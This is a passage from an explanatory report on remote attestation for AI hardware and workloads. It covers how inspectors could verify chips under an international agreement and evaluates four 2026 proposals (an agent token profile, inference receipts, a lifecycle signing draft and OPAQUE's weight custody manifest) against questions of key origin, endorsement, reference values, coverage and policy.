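| Meaning of missing evidence | No key, and no loss | No prompts, and no loss | A possible violation |

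The last row changes the policy most. The developer can ignore a server that never attests, but an inspector needs a register of every chip, a deadline for each one to report, and a consequence for missing it, such as a visit.

### When the machine's owner is the suspect

A domestic regulator has the easier task, because it can inspect premises and fine companies that lie. Ansari lists TEE attestation among the mechanisms best suited to domestic regulation. A company could use it to show that a particular model took a required safety test, without revealing the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats hardware attestation as a tool for independent audits that can reduce how much anyone must trust a single party. Ansari also reports Brundage and colleagues' four-level scheme for AI audits. Its highest level combines attestation with short-notice inspections, and they consider it "not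 yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Ansari's ratings for 20 hardware mechanisms show how uneven the field is:

| Mechanism | Feasibility in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Deployable now |
| Remote attestation built on commercial TEEs | Near term |
| Chip location by timing signals | Near term in software |
| Attestation that withstands a hostile state | Needs research and development |
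| Counting a chip's computations in hardware | Needs research and development |
| Large training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically | Speculative |

The survey estimates that new on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Its rating for workload attestation relies partly on older sources, which state that confidential computing can't span several GPUs. Servers with eight protected GPUs now exist, but large training runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs. MITRE still lists attestation for training across many servers as future work.

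Ansari argues for tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware when the adversary is a state that owns the machines. The owner may be able to break a chip, but should leave traces that an inspector can find. Part of the argument is that a state can't edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. That is plausible for work under a microscope, but recent attacks on attestation keys are much quicker. Suppose a state declares 1,000 GPUs in 125 Intel servers. The TEE.fail researchers needed about 15 minutes to extract a processor's key, so one technician could attack all 125 servers in about 31 hours. The state could then send forged evidence for its whole declared fleet. Seals and cameras are therefore essential, because the technician still has to open each server, and they can detect that.

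The manufacturer's nationality is a separate problem, since AMD and NVIDIA are both American. If China were inspecting an American data centre, the evidence would depend on certificates from companies that the US government could order to cooperate, and AMD can probably derive its chips' keys itself. If the United States were inspecting a Chinese data centre, the inspector would find the certificates more credible, but China would worry that the chips leaked its secrets or let the US government disable them. Ansari concludes that better engineering alone can't resolve these sovereignty objections.

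One way around the problem is to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre:

1. Devices on the outside connections hash all the traffic, while the owner stores the traffic itself.
2. The hashes go to the inspector over an optical fibre. A passive splitter gives the owner a copy, so the owner can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
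3. The inspector later picks hashes at random. The owner must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared computations without showing the data to the inspector.

If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, $k$ random checks find at least one false record with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks find one 96 percent of the time. The design needs physical monitoring to ensure that no other connections exist, and it targets the export of secret results, not the secret computation. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

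A second survey, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), covers 20 ways to govern models in use. Fifteen build on technology already in commercial production, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. These assessments are mostly one person's judgments. A second rater checked seven of the 20 feasibility ratings, agreed with five and was more cautious about the other two.

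Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about declared chips. They expect a treaty to work for these if all are in monitored facilities with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and on-chip checks. Where doubt remains, inspectors can have the chips switched off. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether any state would agree to this.

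Hidden chips are harder to monitor than declared ones, and attestation can't find them because an undeclared chip sends no evidence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company, but has located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. As dangerous models come to need less computing power, violators will be able to use smaller buildings, and the search for hidden chips will fail before the monitoring of declared ones does.

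## Testing published AI attestation proposals against the requirements

The developer's nine-line trust policy was written for a single server. A published format could save other developers some of that work, and several groups proposed formats for AI workloads in 2026. This section tests four of them against the five questions about key origin, endorsement, reference values, coverage and policy.

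Three of the four proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, which are not IETF standards. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless someone posts a new version. One of the three has "Standards Track" in its header, but that records only the status its author hopes it will reach. Two had expired by December 2026, one in August and the other in October, and the third runs until January 2027.

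The fourth proposal, whose specification has not reached version 1.0, comes from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. OPAQUE is also one of five organisations behind TRACE, a format for runtime evidence about AI agents that the Linux Foundation will govern, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*.

### What each proposal is for

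*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) defines 13 claims that an AI agent can present before another system grants it access. In the main example, a company's agent attests the hash of its model and how long it keeps data before calling a protected API. Other claims identify the training dataset, the APIs the agent may call and its software components. Two of the 13 apply only to mobile networks. The platform's token can contain a token for the agent, which can contain one for each model, so several parties can sign.

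Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a signed record of a single answer. Each receipt has 16 required claims, including hashes of the model, the request, the response and the hardware's attestation report. The software that ran the model signs the receipt from inside the TEE. In a benchmark from the draft's first version, the hashing and signing for one receipt took only about 37 microseconds.

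Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes that a model's provider sign a record for the training data, the finished weights, any quantized version, the deployment and each answer. Each record refers to an earlier one, so an auditor can trace an answer back to the training data.

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is for model developers who send encrypted weights to someone else's servers and want to control which machines can decrypt them. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the serving software that may receive the key, as OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The developer signs it together with a custodian, who runs the key-release service.

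The custody manifest therefore applies before the server has the weights. An inference receipt comes too late to protect them, because the server must already be using them to produce an answer.

### Where the keys come from and who vouches for them

The agent profile has no rules for generating or storing attestation keys. Messous and colleagues recommend tying the claims to hardware-rooted attestation "where available", so a token signed with a key stored in an ordinary file can also follow the profile.

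Under the proposed endorsement rules, the verifier checks the platform's signature against a hardware trust anchor, and the platform's owner endorses the key that the AI operator uses. The owner's endorsement is a problem on a rented server. If the owner is the cloud provider, it could endorse a key of its own and sign false claims about the agent.

The first version of the inference receipt, from March, did not define how the receipt's signing key relates to the hardware. Tsyrulnikov only recommended generating the key inside the TEE and putting the public key in the hardware's attestation report. The July version has a section on binding the key to the hardware. A separate verifier must still check the binding and the hardware evidence behind it, following each platform's procedures.

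The July version names AWS and Intel as examples of endorsers. AWS both makes the Nitro hardware and runs the cloud that uses it, so a developer who regards AWS as the adversary gains little from a Nitro receipt.

Sharif gives the most detailed rules for keys, but they cover the model provider's keys, not the server's. A root key stays in a hardware security module for years and signs a key for each family of models. That key signs the deployment records, and each deployment has its own key for signing answers. The provider publishes the public keys at its own web address. These rules make the provider's signature hard to forge, but they don't help a customer judge the machine that runs the model. The deployment record has a field for hardware evidence, but Sharif doesn't specify which manufacturer must have endorsed the key that signs the evidence.

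According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the key-release service for the custody manifest checks certificate chains, signatures and revocation. The deployer configures the roots. The published descriptions don't cover where a chip's key came from. Pogorelec also notes that the service can't detect an extracted key, which OPAQUE acknowledges. The developer would still need the list of known machines.

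### Which values the verifier compares

The custody manifest specifies reference values most clearly, because it lists the accepted measurements and both signatures cover them. The key-release service must also be configured in advance to accept only the manifest the parties approved. Otherwise an attacker could write a more permissive manifest and sign it with two keys of their own.

Messous and colleagues recommend looking up model hashes in an authoritative registry, such as a secure model catalogue, but they don't name one or set rules for who may add entries. Their examples also mistakenly label SHA-384 hashes with the number −44, which the algorithm registry they cite assigns to SHA-512. A verifier following that registry would therefore expect a 64-byte hash but receive a 48-byte one.

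In the lifecycle draft, the reference value comes from the provider's own signed record of the weights. The draft makes it optional to compare the hash in an answer's signature with known-good versions.

The March version of the inference receipt defined five optional policy checks, covering the receipt's age, nonce, model, platform type and possible reuse. None of them compared the hardware measurements with reference values, so a receipt from modified software could pass if its measurements had the right length. In July, Tsyrulnikov made explicit that checking a receipt doesn't include this comparison, which a separate verifier has to do.

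### Which parts of the workload the claims cover

All three drafts have a claim for the weights but leave out much of what else determines a model's output. The agent profile lists prompts and tools only as possible future additions, and has no claim for tokenizers or adapters. The receipt includes a hash of the request, which ties the receipt to one input, but it leaves sampling settings for a future version. Operators can't add a claim for these settings in the meantime, because a validator must reject any claim it doesn't recognise. The lifecycle draft covers individual training documents and the error that quantization adds to each layer, but not the software that runs the model.

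Some claims describe things that nobody can measure at start-up. In the agent profile, a data-retention policy of "none" is a written promise. The receipt has a field for the workload's security mode, which in the March version can be "FullAttestation", but software that had skipped attestation could write the same value.

The proposals leave a larger gap in attesting the developer's eight GPUs. Tsyrulnikov leaves GPU evidence out of the receipt and forbids anyone to present a receipt as proof that a GPU was in confidential mode. The July version also supports only AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX, so the developer's AMD server could not issue a valid receipt. The agent profile has no claim for GPUs. The custody manifest can require GPU evidence, but the published descriptions don't specify whether the key-release service counts the GPUs or checks that all eight are different.

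### Who decides whether to act

Messous and colleagues have the verifier reject the whole token if any nested part fails, unless the deployment's policy allows an exception. They say these rules "MUST be defined by the deployment policy". Tsyrulnikov's policy checks were also configurable in March, with a recommendation that verifiers document which ones they enforce.

Sharif specifies more of the procedure. A customer checks the signature on an answer, confirms that the timestamp is recent (the recommended limit is 300 seconds) and refuses a nonce that has appeared before. If the provider has removed the signing key from its published list because of a compromise, the customer must reject the answer. Sharif gives no rule for hardware that fails attestation.

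The custody manifest is a policy for releasing keys. It also requires a running server to renew its authorisation at set intervals. A server that misses a renewal must stop serving and erase its key. Siddique warns that a change of state in Python code does not prove that the key has left memory.

The published descriptions mention no list of permitted machines or locations and don't specify who may act as custodian. The company that runs the servers should not have that role.

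### What the public demonstration tested

In OPAQUE's public demonstration, the key-release service handles two requests. Siddique, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, ran the demonstration with version 0.28.2 of the software. The service released the key for the first request, which reported an approved measurement. It refused the second because the reported measurement was not in the manifest.

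The demonstration used no protected hardware. As Pogorelec explains, the key-release service and the workload run in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The second request failed because the script reported a changed measurement, but an attacker who could forge evidence would report the approved one. The demonstration therefore tests whether the service compares the values correctly, but not whether someone could deceive it.

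OPAQUE's suite of 91 tests has the same limit. It uses synthetic certificate roots and skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence, and Siddique describes a passing run as a self-test, not independent certification. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. Those runs are more relevant to the developer, but others can't repeat them using the public demonstration. Before relying on the manifest, the developer should run the exchange on the rented server with all eight GPUs, then submit replayed evidence and evidence from an unlisted machine.

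### The results in one table

"Left to the deployment" means the proposal assigns the job to whoever runs or checks the system. "Absent" means the proposal has no rule. "Not stated" applies only to the custody manifest, where the published descriptions do not settle the point.

| Question | Agent profile | Inference receipt | Lifecycle draft | Custody manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key origin | Absent | Binding of the receipt's key: specified. Hardware key: left to the deployment | Provider's keys: specified. Server's hardware key: absent | Not stated |
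| Endorsement | Who endorses each layer: specified. Accepted roots: left to the deployment | Left to the deployment | Provider's keys: specified. Hardware: absent | Certificate and revocation checks: specified. Accepted roots: left to the deployment |
| Reference values | Left to the deployment | Left to the deployment | Weights: specified. Software and firmware: absent | Serving software: specified |
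| Coverage | Model: specified. GPUs: absent | Model, request and response: specified. GPUs: left to the deployment | Training data, weights and answers: specified. Serving software: absent | Serving software, and GPUs if the policy requires them: specified |
| Policy | Left to the deployment | Left to the deployment | Checks on answers: specified. Checks on hardware: absent | Release and renewal: specified. Permitted machines: not stated |

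The custody manifest is the only one of the four proposals designed for releasing weights, and it serves the developer's purpose best. None of the four fully accounts for where the hardware's key came from.

### Tracing a model hash back to the hardware

A claim can lack support even where the table entry is "Specified". Suppose the developer's customers pay for the 70-billion-parameter model, but the company running the service secretly substitutes a smaller one and reports the old hash. Customers can detect the swap only if the hash depends on something the company can't simply assert.

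In the agent profile, the hash is in the agent's token. The AI operator signs that token, the platform's owner endorses the operator's key, and the chip signs the platform's report. However, the chip's launch measurement covers the agent's code, not weights that arrive later. Messous and colleagues want a trusted parent, rather than the agent itself, to report the hash, but their diagram of signers places the hash in the token that the operator signs. The complete example in their appendix is a single token with no hardware measurements. Unless a deployment provides evidence that measured code computed the hash and held the signing key, the hash can be traced only to the operator, the party under suspicion.

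The inference receipt allows a longer trace, which a customer on an Intel server could follow like this:

1. The workload's key signs the receipt, which contains the model's hash.
2. The receipt also contains the hash of a hardware report. The customer obtains that report and checks that it matches.
3. The customer checks that the report contains the workload's public key. Without this step, anyone could make a receipt that refers to somebody else's genuine report.
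4. The customer verifies the report's signature up to Intel's root.

Including a copy of the public key in a receipt can't replace the third step. In another individual draft, *AI Attestation Receipts*, Chueayen (2026) explains that such a key establishes the receipt's integrity but not who issued it.

These four steps identify the code that signed the receipt, but the model's hash is still a value reported by that code. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that the claim alone does not prove that the workload loaded or ran the model. To finish the trace, the customer or an auditor has to read the measured code and confirm that it hashes the same weights it loads. The secret replacement would then fail, because software altered to report a false hash would have a different measurement.

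The lifecycle draft puts the hash in the signed record of each answer. The deployment's key signs that record, a model-signing key certifies the deployment's key, and the provider's root key is at the top of the chain. This chain reaches a key in hardware, but that key is in the provider's security module, not the server.

The hardware evidence in the deployment record could provide the missing connection, but Sharif does not require it to contain the answer-signing key or the hash of the weights. Neither of the draft's two verification procedures checks the evidence either. A provider that replaced the model could therefore sign the old hash and pass every step. Sharif lists such silent replacement as a threat, but the provider who would carry it out holds all the keys. The signatures would still help in a dispute, because a customer who proved the replacement by other means could show that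 the provider had signed a false statement.

The custody manifest instead has the builder state which weights the policy protects, while the hardware evidence covers the software that will receive the key. This suits a builder who encrypts each model version under a separate key. A customer who wants to know which model answered still needs a report made after the model loads, and the published descriptions don't mention one.

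### What a format may leave open

One possible defense of the three drafts is that a format for claims should not choose trust anchors or policy. A mobile operator and a bank may both need a standard way to report a model's hash, but they need different rules for acting on it. *AEP over RATS* (Sokolov, 2026) likewise separates the verifier's findings from the relying party's decision to act, as the IETF's architecture does.

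Trust anchors also change faster than formats. A format written in 2025 that listed AMD's Milan processors as acceptable would have needed a new version in 2026, after researchers extracted the processors' key seeds.

This is a good defence of the inference receipt, because Tsyrulnikov states what a receipt doesn't prove and who has to check the rest. It works less well for the agent profile, where hardware is optional, so two tokens with identical claims can deserve very different amounts of trust. The profile also permits two encodings and fixes no signing algorithm, so it isn't a full profile in RFC 9711's sense.

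The defence fails for the lifecycle draft's hardware field because the draft doesn't require anyone to check the evidence. A format can let each deployment choose which manufacturers to accept, but it must require that check. Without it, a provider can put anything in the field and the record will look as if hardware supported it.

Even a reasonable gap is acceptable only if the relying party can find out how the deployment filled it. The developer and the cloud provider can agree on the details in a contract. The users of a public chatbot can't, so the company that runs it has to publish them:

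- where each signing key originates, which code can use it, and where the hardware evidence contains its public half
- the fingerprints of the accepted root certificates, and the name of any company whose verification service the user must trust
- the accepted measurements, with source code or an auditor's report that explains what they identify
- for each claim, which component computed it, from which bytes and at what time, and which parts of the workload no claim covers
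- the minimum firmware versions, age limits and permitted machines, and what the service does when a check fails

For the model hash on the developer's server, the fourth entry could read: "SHA-256 of all 140 GB of decrypted weights, computed in protected memory by the measured inference server as it loads them. The hash does not cover adapters or later changes in GPU memory." A customer could then ask an auditor to confirm that the published code computes the hash this way.

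The company should date the document and update it with every new image. If it can't provide the first two entries, it should describe its tokens as signed by the operator, not attested by hardware.
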